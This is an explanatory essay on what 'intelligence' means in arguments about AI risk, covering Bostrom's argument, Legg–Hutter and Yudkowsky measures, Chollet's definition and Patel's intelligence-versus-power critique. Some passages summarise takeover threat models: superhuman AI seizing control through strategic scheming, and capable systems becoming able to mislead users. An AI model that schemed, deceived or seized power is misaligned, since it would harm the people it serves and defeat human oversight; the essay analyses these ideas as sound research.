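# Intelligence as cross-domain competence in arguments about AI risk

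## What does "intelligence" mean in arguments about AI risk?

In arguments about the risks of advanced AI, "intelligence" usually means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. A domain is a set of tasks that call for similar knowledge and methods, such as chess, physics or electoral politics. A chess program has specific competence, which is skill in one domain. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and perform well in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. People have a good deal of it, and the worry is that machines might have much more.

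Some critics of defining intelligence as cross-domain competence say the definition describes power rather than intelligence. Others doubt that skill in one domain carries over to others, or that a single general ability exists. The dispute is partly about words, but well-known arguments that AI could be dangerous use the definition as a premise, so their strength depends on what "intelligence" means.

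### The argument in four steps

The usual argument runs like this:

1. AI developers build systems that are more intelligent than people.
2. The intelligence of these systems applies in many domains, from engineering to persuasion.
3. Competence in those domains brings power, which is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world by any means, including money, office, allies and tools.
4. The systems may use that power for goals that people do not share.

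Published versions divide the argument into different steps. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a critical essay, reconstructs it as four premises: somebody will probably build a superintelligence within decades or centuries; it will probably become so powerful that nothing on Earth could stop it; it will then take most of the resources in the reachable universe; and it will use them in ways that conflict with human values. Breadth is not a separate premise because a superintelligence is by definition better than people in virtually all domains.

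If breadth is part of what "more intelligent" means, the second step is true by definition, but the first is harder to establish because it requires someone to build a machine that outdoes people at engineering, persuasion, strategy and nearly everything else. If "more intelligent" means only a higher score on some test of reasoning, the first step is much easier to grant, but the second becomes a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

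Arguments about AI risk treat intelligence as a cause of power. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) argued that humanity dominates the planet because of its brains, not its muscles or teeth, since brains produced complex societies and their accumulated technology. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes how superhuman AI systems might similarly take control of the future through exceptional skill at designing technology and at strategic scheming.

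The last step requires that intelligence and goals can vary independently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent it is. For example, a brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis concerns which combinations are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce. It uses "intelligence" in a fairly thin sense, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom about which ends are worth having. Bostrom also noted that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means in every domain.

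So "intelligence" has to mean something that machines can have more of than people, that applies across many fields, that gets results, and that does not determine which goals are pursued. The standard definition acquired these properties gradually over about fifty years.

### How the definition developed

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. He called this an intelligence explosion, now the usual term for a hypothesised process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate.

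A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process, although its successors would have to become much broader before they surpassed people at all other intellectual activities. Good was hopeful about the process. He wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

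Good used human activities as his list and did not explain what made them intellectual. Later writers adopted the wording of *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Legg and Hutter sought a notion of intelligence that would fit people, dogs, flies and robots alike. They gathered ten definitions, mostly by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, had stressed adapting oneself to circumstances, W. V. Bingham solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg skill at attaining whatever one wants in life. Legg and Hutter found that nearly all the definitions treated intelligence as a property of an individual who deals with an environment and succeeds at something there. What counts as success depends on the individual's goals, which the definitions leave open. Success also requires learning,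 because nobody knows an environment completely in advance. Legg and Hutter therefore summarized the definitions in one sentence, in which intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

Legg and Hutter deliberately listed no mental faculties. Reasoning, planning and memory matter in their account only through the results that they produce, so a machine that got the same results by quite alien means would be just as intelligent. Their "environments", however, are not the same thing as domains. The term covers situations, tasks and problems of every kind. A chess program meets an enormous variety of positions without ever leaving chess, and a wide range of environments amounts to a wide range of domains only when the environments come from different fields. (Legg and Hutter also turned their sentence into a formula, which raises problems of its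 own.)

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute now called MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", emphasizing competence across domains. In his example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam that uses a honeycomb structure for strength. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was limited to one domain, like the bee. If Kasparov had been free to win by any means, he could have knocked the machine off the table, and it could not have predicted or prevented this because it could only play chess.

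"Optimization" here means steering events towards outcomes that the agent prefers. "Efficient" distinguishes intelligence from natural selection, which works across domains, having produced both the hive and the dam, but uses enormous resources to run millions of real trials. Yudkowsky did not use "cross-domain" to mean every imaginable domain. The no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics rule out a method that does well in all possible universes, and he described the human range as something like fairly simple processes in an orderly world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar concession in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that almost any human plan fails in interstellar space or the Earth's crust, and that people cannot sense electrical fields in water. Generality is how widely a system's competence spreads, as distinct from how high it reaches in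 any one domain. Human generality is large compared with a beaver's but still limited.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser joined these two lines of thought in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*. He read Legg and Hutter's sentence as a description of optimization power, roughly how small a target an agent hits among possible outcomes, ranked by its own preferences. If two agents have equal optimization power but one needs far more resources, the one that needs fewer seems more intelligent, so he proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. An inefficient system that runs on a vast data centre can do more harm than an efficient one on a laptop, so this ratio is an odd measure of danger, though it may be the right way to compare intelligence.

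Muehlhauser admitted that the definition was imprecise but defended using it. He argued that engineers made decades of progress on self-driving cars without settling whether the term covered a car that followed a buried cable, or the 1995 Navlab car, which drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. He also thought we should judge a machine by its outward performance. For most purposes, the pressing questions are whether an AI system can replace human workers or improve its own abilities, and we can answer those without knowing whether it is conscious.

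Bostrom then defined machine intelligence by comparison with people again. In his 2014 book, machines match people in general intelligence when they have common sense and can learn, reason and plan "across a wide range of natural and abstract domains". A superintelligence is an intellect that far outdoes people at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest". The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of Bostrom's definitions, in which a superintelligence must outdo "the best current human minds", but only in "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks points out that the plural "domains" is necessary because computers have long beaten people in single domains such as arithmetic, and nobody thinks speed at arithmetic makes a calculator a superior mind.

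Bostrom loosened I. J. Good's "all" to "virtually all", and in one version to "many". Good's definition would exclude a system that outdid every living physicist, programmer and strategist but could not write a decent comic novel, even though that inability would not make the system any safer. Bostrom's wording would probably include it.

### Other meanings, and the case for "capabilities"

Many readers will associate intelligence with IQ, which is different from cross-domain competence. An IQ score places a person within a group. The original quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like an ordinary twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests fit scores to a bell curve with an average of 100. Legg and Hutter rejected such a scale for machines because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and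 the group changes whenever the technology does. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but that performance on the tests' puzzles correlates with wider abilities only in humans, if at all. A high score therefore does not imply that a machine has those wider abilities.

Another tradition equates intelligence with abstract reasoning. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for American children, called it the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter objected that this only shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. The definition still has some appeal for people who worry that "achieving goals across domains" just describes power. A 2026 essay, *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, raises that objection and mentions the alternative of defining intelligence as manipulating abstract concepts and rotating shapes.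 But someone can be excellent at rotating shapes and very bad at getting a budget through a parliament, so under this definition the claim that intelligence leads to power needs much more support.

Some AI safety researchers prefer the words "capabilities" or "competence" to "intelligence". People associate "intelligence" with consciousness and human feelings, neither of which a machine needs to be dangerous. They also dismiss each new achievement as not "true" intelligence, and they think of mathematics before politics, although skill at manipulating people may matter more to the risk. Without the word, the argument is that developers are on course to build generally capable systems and that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower people. One can discuss both claims by asking what a system can do.

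The proposal might avoid the kind of confusion that arose in a public debate between the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, they spent much of the debate on the nature of intelligence. Mitchell argued that a machine that misread incomplete instructions should not be called "truly intelligent". Even if she is right about the term, such a machine could still be very capable in other ways.

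The change of vocabulary does not remove every difficulty. In Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel objects that many arguments for AI catastrophe rest on fuzzy, abstract concepts such as general intelligence and optimisation power, and "general capabilities" is hardly more precise until someone lists them. Proponents of the new vocabulary argue that the listed capabilities tend to arrive together, so developers may not be able to pick the useful ones and leave out deception. They reason that a system that models the world and its users well enough to be helpful may thereby become able to mislead them. This is a claim about how abilities are connected, and "cross-domain" can refer to at least three kinds of connection.

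### Three claims inside "cross-domain"

Abilities may be correlated, so that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. For example, pupils with high marks in mathematics tend to have high marks in history. Psychologists summarise the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests with a statistical factor, the g factor. A correlation alone doesn't show its cause, which might be a single general ability, good health, or parents who insist on homework.

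Abilities may also transfer, which means that learning one thing improves performance at another. For example, someone who speaks Spanish learns Portuguese quickly because the two languages are closely related. Far transfer occurs between domains with little in common, as it would if chess lessons made a person better at diplomacy.

The remaining possibility is that one learning capacity acquires many separate skills. The same woman learns to drive, then to cook, then to keep accounts, even though driving doesn't help her cook. Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as the "capacity to acquire capacity", one of those Legg and Hutter collected, fits this case well. So does the example of the person who learns from the bee and the beaver.

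Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, people's minds could consist of separate faculties, each useful in only one domain. If good childhood nutrition strengthened all the faculties, well-fed people would do better at everything. Their abilities would correlate, but practicing one skill would never help with another, and nobody could learn anything for which they lacked a faculty.

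Now suppose that people have only two abilities, playing the piano and typing, and that both depend on nimble fingers. An hour at the piano improves typing a little, so there is transfer. But people who spend their days at the piano have little time to type, and the best pianists may well be below-average typists. The two abilities are not positively correlated, and people can't learn anything else.

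Finally, suppose everyone has the same unrestricted ability to learn, and learning one subject has no effect on any other. Any of these people could become a surgeon or a sailor, but since they all have the same number of hours, those who know more surgery will tend to know less sailing. They can all learn any subject with a single capacity, even though there is no transfer between subjects and no positive correlation between how much people know in each.

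Cognitive skills in real minds probably relate to one another in a mix of ways. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* suggests that human cognitive skills sometimes support one another, sometimes have little connection, and sometimes interfere with one another.

The three claims require different evidence and have different implications for AI risk. If abilities correlate across AI systems, a high score in programming is a reason to expect skill at persuasion, though a correlation among people does not establish one among machines. If abilities transfer, a company that trains a system only to program may unintentionally make it more persuasive. If a system is a general learner, its present scores may be a poor guide to what it could do later, because it could be bad at persuasion today and become good at it given time, data and people to practise on.

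## Can competence across domains be measured?

A person is clearly competent in more domains than Deep Blue, but closer comparisons are harder. If one AI system programs brilliantly and negotiates badly while another does both fairly well, it isn't obvious which has more cross-domain intelligence. Researchers have proposed measures based on average success, on how rarely chance would produce a result as good, on how efficiently a system learns, and on how evenly its successes are distributed. Using any of these measures requires choosing tasks, and that choice often determines the ranking.

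### A weighted sum over environments

Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula by treating every task as an exchange of signals. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so the environment determines what counts as success. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess "one", which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count can learn to guess "none" or "two" instead.

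An agent's intelligence is then a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent, μ for an environment, and Υ (upsilon) for the agent's intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will print it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit of complexity.

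There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will tend to do well.

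Suppose there are only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 in the first environment and 0 in the others gets 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.5 in all three gets 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 0.4375, so the specialist ranks higher. A specialist that scores 1 in the third environment and 0 in the others gets 0.125, although it is equally narrow. If each environment had a weight of one third, the generalist would score 0.5 and either specialist would score 0.33.

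The formula therefore combines how well an agent does, how widely it does well, and how heavily its best environments are weighted, so the agent's breadth can't be recovered from the total. For example, an agent that scored 0.875 in the first environment and zero in the others would get 0.4375, the same as the generalist.

Legg and Hutter expected the formula to give Deep Blue a very low score. They compared it with a simple learner that keeps a table of its past observations, actions and rewards. This learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. They ranked it above Deep Blue because, though it would be hopeless at chess, it could learn simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue could do nothing. This ranking seems right as a measure of breadth, but it depends on chess having little weight compared with the simple environments in which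 the learner does better.

Time raises a similar problem. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per round and stick to it, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has earned about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 rounds, the second is ahead by about 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early reward matters. Legg and Hutter avoided a separate setting for this by capping the total reward, but the preference for early or late success is still built into each environment's payout schedule.

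Nobody could run the full test, because no program can compute K for every environment. The formula is meant as an ideal that practical tests could approximate, so it matters whether that ideal is well defined.

### How much the weights can change

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the program for chess is very short. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the role of the language is played by a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. They thought that the choice of machine made little difference to K, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string.

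A fixed number of bits matters little when measuring the complexity of long strings, but it matters more here because an environment's weight halves with each additional bit. A difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how serious the problem is. They described an environment where one first action leads to "heaven", in which the agent receives the full reward forever, and the other leads to "hell", in which it receives nothing. They then chose weights that the theory allows but that gave this environment 99.9% of the total. An agent therefore scores more than 0.999 if it takes the right first action and less than 0.001 if it doesn't, however well or badly it behaves in every other environment.

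They also showed that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum with some choice of reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score, does so if it uses the same reference machine as the test, but it can score close to zero if the machines differ. Hutter had helped to devise the original formula, but this paper of his calls the resulting notion of intelligence "entirely subjective".

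These examples are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to answer this by weighting each machine according to how easily others could simulate it, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from some agreed standard, but then someone has to choose the standard.

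A more practical response is to choose the weights openly. In a note to its working definition, MIRI suggests giving more weight to the preferences and environments that concern us. We care more about whether an AI system can do science than paint abstract art, and more about whether it can achieve its goals in the solar system than inside a black hole. This seems sensible for judging risk, because a high score on a test weighted towards engineering, strategy and persuasion would be a reason to worry, whereas a high score on arbitrary computer-generated environments might not be. But the scores would not be a neutral ranking of minds.

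### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Counting every possible task equally would avoid the need to choose weights, but the resulting measure could not distinguish between learning algorithms. According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety, the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm does equally well on average over all possible learning tasks. An algorithm that does better than chance on some tasks must do worse on others.

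For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of zeros and ones and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences. Each of the four possible openings is followed once by 0 and once by 1, so any fixed rule is right in exactly four of the eight cases. This is true whether the agent repeats the last digit, always answers 1, or looks up its answer in an arbitrary table.

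Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that all agents score the same on a finite version of the Legg–Hutter measure if every environment has equal weight. He also argued that the measure can be unbiased only if the reference machine is constrained. Ranking agents therefore requires unequal weights, and the choice of weights needs a justification.

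The theorems would rule out general intelligence only if it had to work in every conceivable world, though some people have concluded from them that it is impossible. AISafety.info points out that the theorems hold only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. The Bactra Review's *Truth from Trash* notes that the usual statement assumes an "uninformative" prior over problems, meaning that one starts with no reason to expect any problem more than another. One can also imagine an adversary who picks the problem to defeat the chosen method.

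The world we live in has regularities. Objects that fell yesterday fall today, most people dislike being insulted, and the same arithmetic works in a bank and on a building site. An agent that exploits such regularities can do better than its rivals in physics, cookery and politics, though it would do worse in chaotic worlds that nobody will encounter. The no-free-lunch theorems don't establish how much useful structure these fields share, so finding out requires studying people and AI systems.

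### Optimization power in bits

The Legg–Hutter formula needs a reward, and it isn't clear what reward to assign to a general or a bee. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that needs only a ranking of outcomes. One lists the possible outcomes, orders them by the agent's own preferences, and counts those that are at least as good as the outcome the agent achieved. Dividing the total number of outcomes by this count shows how small a target the agent hit, and the logarithm to base 2 gives the answer in bits:

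optimization power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A driver who has to make ten deliveries can put them in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose that she prefers shorter routes and that only 36 of the possible routes, including the one she picks, are as short as hers or shorter. Those 36 are one in 100,800 of the possible routes, which is about 16.6 bits, and each extra bit would halve that fraction. Finding the single shortest route would have been about 21.8 bits.

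The method works for any agent with preferences, whatever they are, but it assumes that whoever uses it knows what the agent prefers and how to count the outcomes. Yudkowsky accepted that exact figures would be impossible to get for the vast majority of real problems, and defended the idea as a standard for judging rougher methods.

But a rare result isn't always a valuable one. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post from 2012, points out that an AI system might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Such a system would be nothing to fear. The obvious fix is to measure how much better an outcome is, as well as where it ranks. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such attempts, shows that one of these measures can be distorted by adding an imaginary catastrophe with no chance of happening to the list of outcomes.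 The agent's measured power can then fall as low as one likes, because almost all the credit goes to avoiding the catastrophe.

The number of bits also depends on how finely the goal distinguishes between outcomes. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads the next time someone flips it. The system vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. By the definition, it has exerted at most one bit of optimization, because the outcome it wanted already had a probability of about a half.

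A small target is not necessarily difficult to hit, as Shane Legg pointed out in the discussion of Yudkowsky's earlier post *Optimization* (2008). If a huge space slopes smoothly towards the best point, an agent can find that point by following the slope. In a smaller space with no such structure, or with misleading structure, even a larger target may be practically impossible to find.

A commenter called Toby gave an example of the same problem under *Measuring Optimization Power*. One task is to output 10 million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a success counts for 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Another task is to output 10 million bits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so a success counts for fewer bits. Yet this second task is much harder than the first, which a beginner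 can program in a few lines.

Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a person sees the solution at once and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. For an agent that could only try strings at random and hear "yes" or "no", the first task would be the harder one. He thought people are impressed by something more complicated, which should be defined on top of optimization power. The reply is consistent, but it gives Toby most of what he wanted. The bits measure the size of the target, and something else is needed to measure how much intelligence it takes to hit it. Toby accepted that the reply answered most of the question, but asked for an example of measuring intelligence rather than optimization power alone.

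Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence required breadth and efficiency, not just a large number of bits in a single domain. Bits give a common unit, but they don't show how to combine domains. Simply adding them up would make the trivial string of 10 million zeros count for about 600,000 times as much as the driver's route. An agent that did one pointless thing in a very large space of outcomes would outrank an agent that was good at running a business, a hospital and an army.

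### The dispute over dividing by resources

If resource use is ignored, the most powerful method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing optimization power by the resources an agent uses. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense. He recommended a production function, which economists use to describe how the output of a farm or factory depends on its inputs.

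For a wheat farm, the inputs might be land, labour and fertiliser. The production function gives the harvest for each combination of them, so it shows how much more wheat another tonne of fertiliser would produce if nothing else changed. That amount depends on how much fertiliser the farm already uses. A single ratio of wheat to "resources" does not contain this information. For a mind, the inputs would include computing time, memory, data and tools, along with features of the mind itself. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group varied tasks and inputs into sensible categories, and to decide which inputs or features count as intelligence.

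Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) concedes that dividing optimization by resources is "a very naive method". He compares a mind that achieves 40 bits of optimization using a trillion computing operations with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but they may not be equally well designed.

Suppose one mind achieves a 40-bit result in a trillion operations and another achieves an 80-bit result in two trillion. Dividing bits by operations gives them the same score, but their abilities could be very unequal. A blind searcher that makes one random guess per operation will typically find a result of about one in a trillion, or 40 bits, after a trillion guesses. Doubling the number of guesses only halves the size of the target, which adds one bit, so the searcher would reach about 41 bits after two trillion guesses and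 would need about a trillion trillion to reach 80. The first mind could therefore be no better than blind guessing, while the second does in two trillion operations what blind guessing would do in about a trillion trillion.

Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would solve the problem. Economists usually compare inputs and outputs by their market prices, which relies on someone else, such as a hedge fund, to value them. Ideas are also hard to count. A second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first, and the thousand memories that go into an essay have no obvious unit. He wanted to judge a mind from outside, without assuming that it valued its resources correctly. But an observer who sees a mind give up two units of computing time for one of memory can't tell whether memory is worth that much or the mind is using its computing time badly.

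Yudkowsky nevertheless called his own division "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter. If the measure ignored them, natural selection would look as intelligent as human engineers, who he thought would produce far better designs if they had as much time and as many trials. But that comparison ranks agents only when they have the same resources, and he accepted that he might have to settle for a partial ordering.

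Agents could be ranked by a partial ordering, in which some pairs have no ranking. One agent would rank above another if, with the same resources, it did at least as well in every domain and better in at least one. This avoids weights and common units, because one never has to compare a chess result with a gardening result, but a single exception blocks the ranking. For example, Deep Blue beats almost everyone at chess, so almost nobody would rank above it.

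Even this cautious method fails if every possible environment counts. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent ranks above any other in this sense across all environments that a computer could simulate. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards one forever and punishes the other. So a partial ordering also needs a restricted list of domains, though it doesn't need weights for them.

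### Learning as efficiency

Another odd consequence of Legg and Hutter's formula, shown by Leike and Hutter, is that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The table lists what the best agent would do in every situation up to some round, chosen late enough that later rewards hardly matter. The table has learned nothing, because whoever wrote it had to work out every action beforehand.

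In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chess programs, for example, surpassed every human player without getting better at anything else. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less knowledge and practice to reach a given skill, and if it can use that skill in situations that differ more from those in which it practised.

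The calculation uses three quantities. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, experience is the information it receives while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the final task goes beyond that experience. Very roughly, the score is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience, averaged over the tasks. Suppose two systems learn a new card game to the same standard, so they would get equal marks on a test of playing skill alone. In invented units, the difficulty is 20 and each system has priors of 10. The first system needs 10 units of experience and scores 20 ÷ (10 + 10) = 1. The second needs 190 units and scores 20 ÷ (10 + 190) = 0.1.

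Chollet also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people share, such as counting and the idea of an object, so extra knowledge should help as little as possible. This is difficult to enforce because developers can train a system on thousands of similar puzzles. The three quantities are also difficult to calculate for real systems. Chollet defined them with the same notion of shortest programs that Legg and Hutter used, so his exact formula is no easier to compute than theirs.

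Chollet's definition suits the idea of intelligence as one capacity that acquires many separate skills, but it is less suited to measuring present competence. A company might use vast amounts of data and computing power to train a system that is expert in engineering, law and persuasion. The system would have learned inefficiently, but it would still be an expert in all three. For the same reason, a gifted child scores higher on Chollet's measure than a mediocre adult who can do far more. The measure may indicate how well a system would cope with an unfamiliar field, which also matters for risk, especially if the system can gather its own experience.

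Like a weighted sum, an average over tasks can hide a system's failure to learn some of them. A system that learns half the tasks with an efficiency of 2 and can't learn the others has an average of 1, the same as a system that learns every task with an efficiency of 1. One can narrow or widen the range of tasks to see where the first system fails.

### Separating generality from level

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021) proposed using two numbers instead of one. Since every real agent has limited resources and fails at some level of difficulty, they consider an agent general if it succeeds at nearly all tasks up to its limit and fails beyond it. A specialised agent solves some very hard tasks but fails at some easy ones.

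Capability and generality can both be measured by sorting tasks by difficulty and finding the share that the agent solves at each level. Capability is the area under the resulting curve, so it rises with every success. Generality depends on how sharply the curve drops. It is at its maximum if the agent solves everything up to a certain level and nothing above it. If the agent's successes and failures overlap over a wide range of difficulty, generality is low. Generality is defined as 1 divided by the spread of this range.

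A hypothetical test covers four domains, each with equal numbers of tasks at difficulty levels 1 to 4. Three agents take the test, and each solves every task up to some maximum difficulty in each domain.

| Agent | Ceilings in the four domains | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | unlimited |
| Uneven agent | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

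In this simple case, capability is the average of the ceilings, and the spread is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from that average. All three agents have the same capability, so they would count as equally intelligent on a single total, but they differ in generality. An agent with a ceiling of 1 in every domain would also have unlimited generality, but only half the capability. An agent can therefore be extremely general and still unimpressive, so judging danger requires both capability and generality.

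Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures of capability and generality to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that some very specialised agents had high capability. This supports treating generality as a separate property, although the researchers stress that the results depend on how one measures difficulty. A calculator can easily multiply two twenty-digit numbers, which is hard for a person, but it cannot recognise a friend's face, which a person does easily. Many machines will therefore seem to solve hard tasks and fail at easy ones if difficulty is measured by what people find hard, but the same machines might look much more regular if it is measured by the computing power that a task requires.

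The measure also records domains only indirectly. Suppose an agent solves a random half of the tasks at each level. It has the same curve as the specialist and the same generality of 0.5, even though its successes are spread over all four domains. To tell the two apart, one has to keep each domain's results separate.

The scores also depend on how the domains are divided. If the two domains the specialist is good at are forms of chess, and a test designer replaces them with six chess variants, the specialist has a ceiling of 4 in six domains and 0 in two. Its capability rises from 2 to 3 and its generality from 0.5 to about 0.58, although it has learned nothing new.

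### Comparing two agents

Of these measures, only the one by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could show that one agent is more general than another regardless of which is more capable. It would need an agreed set of domains, similar numbers of tasks from each, and a difficulty scale that both sides accept. Legg and Hutter's sum can't do this because it lets a high score in one environment make up for failure in others, and single indices that combine the test scores of current AI systems share this limitation. Optimization power needs another rule for combining domains. Chollet's measure can show that one agent learns more efficiently over a chosen range, which is evidence about what it could become rather than how widely it is competent now.

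For many purposes, it may be enough to set a standard in each domain, such as the work of a competent professional, and count the domains in which an agent meets it. This cruder method loses a lot of detail, but it avoids treating scores in different domains as if they had the same unit. Even within one subject, a student who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four, and comparing a point in chess with a point in diplomacy is harder still.

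Bostrom requires a superintelligence to far outdo people in virtually all domains of interest. One could check this domain by domain without deciding how much each one matters, but someone must still decide which domains are of interest. When two agents are as far apart as a person and Deep Blue, almost any reasonable list of domains will produce the same ranking. When one AI system is better at physics and programming and another is better at negotiation and teaching, the ranking may depend on whether physics counts as one domain or twenty.

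## Does the definition make the most powerful person the most intelligent?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across domains, dictators seem to rank very high. Few people have got their way in as many fields as Joseph Stalin, who could order a canal, a steelworks, a film or the death of a rival and usually got what he ordered. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, concluded from such cases that the usual definition of intelligence really describes power.

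### Patel's argument

Patel recalls that someone asked him what intelligence is, and he gave the usual answer about achieving goals across domains. The other person then asked whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considers all three very competent and clever, but says that people who imagine a superintelligence don't imagine a more extreme version of a head of state. His argument goes roughly like this:

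1. Suppose that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. The most powerful rulers can achieve their goals in more domains than anyone else.
3. The most powerful rulers are then the most intelligent people, and Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.
4. Hardly anyone means this by "intelligence", so the definition must be wrong.
5. Suppose instead that intelligence is skill at handling abstract concepts.
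6. The people with the most of this skill, such as physicists, do not run the world.
7. A system could therefore have a great deal of this skill without being powerful.

Patel guesses that extreme power correlates even less with abstract skill than with height. He accepts that an AI system could seek power and a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. But developers currently make AI systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at these tasks has much to do with power.

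Patel thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about how power is gained, because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people work together. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Clever people may also do more for their society than for themselves. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI system to outthink everyone.

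Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. The title of Narayanan's interview on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*, "Intelligence Isn't Power" (2026), summarizes this view.

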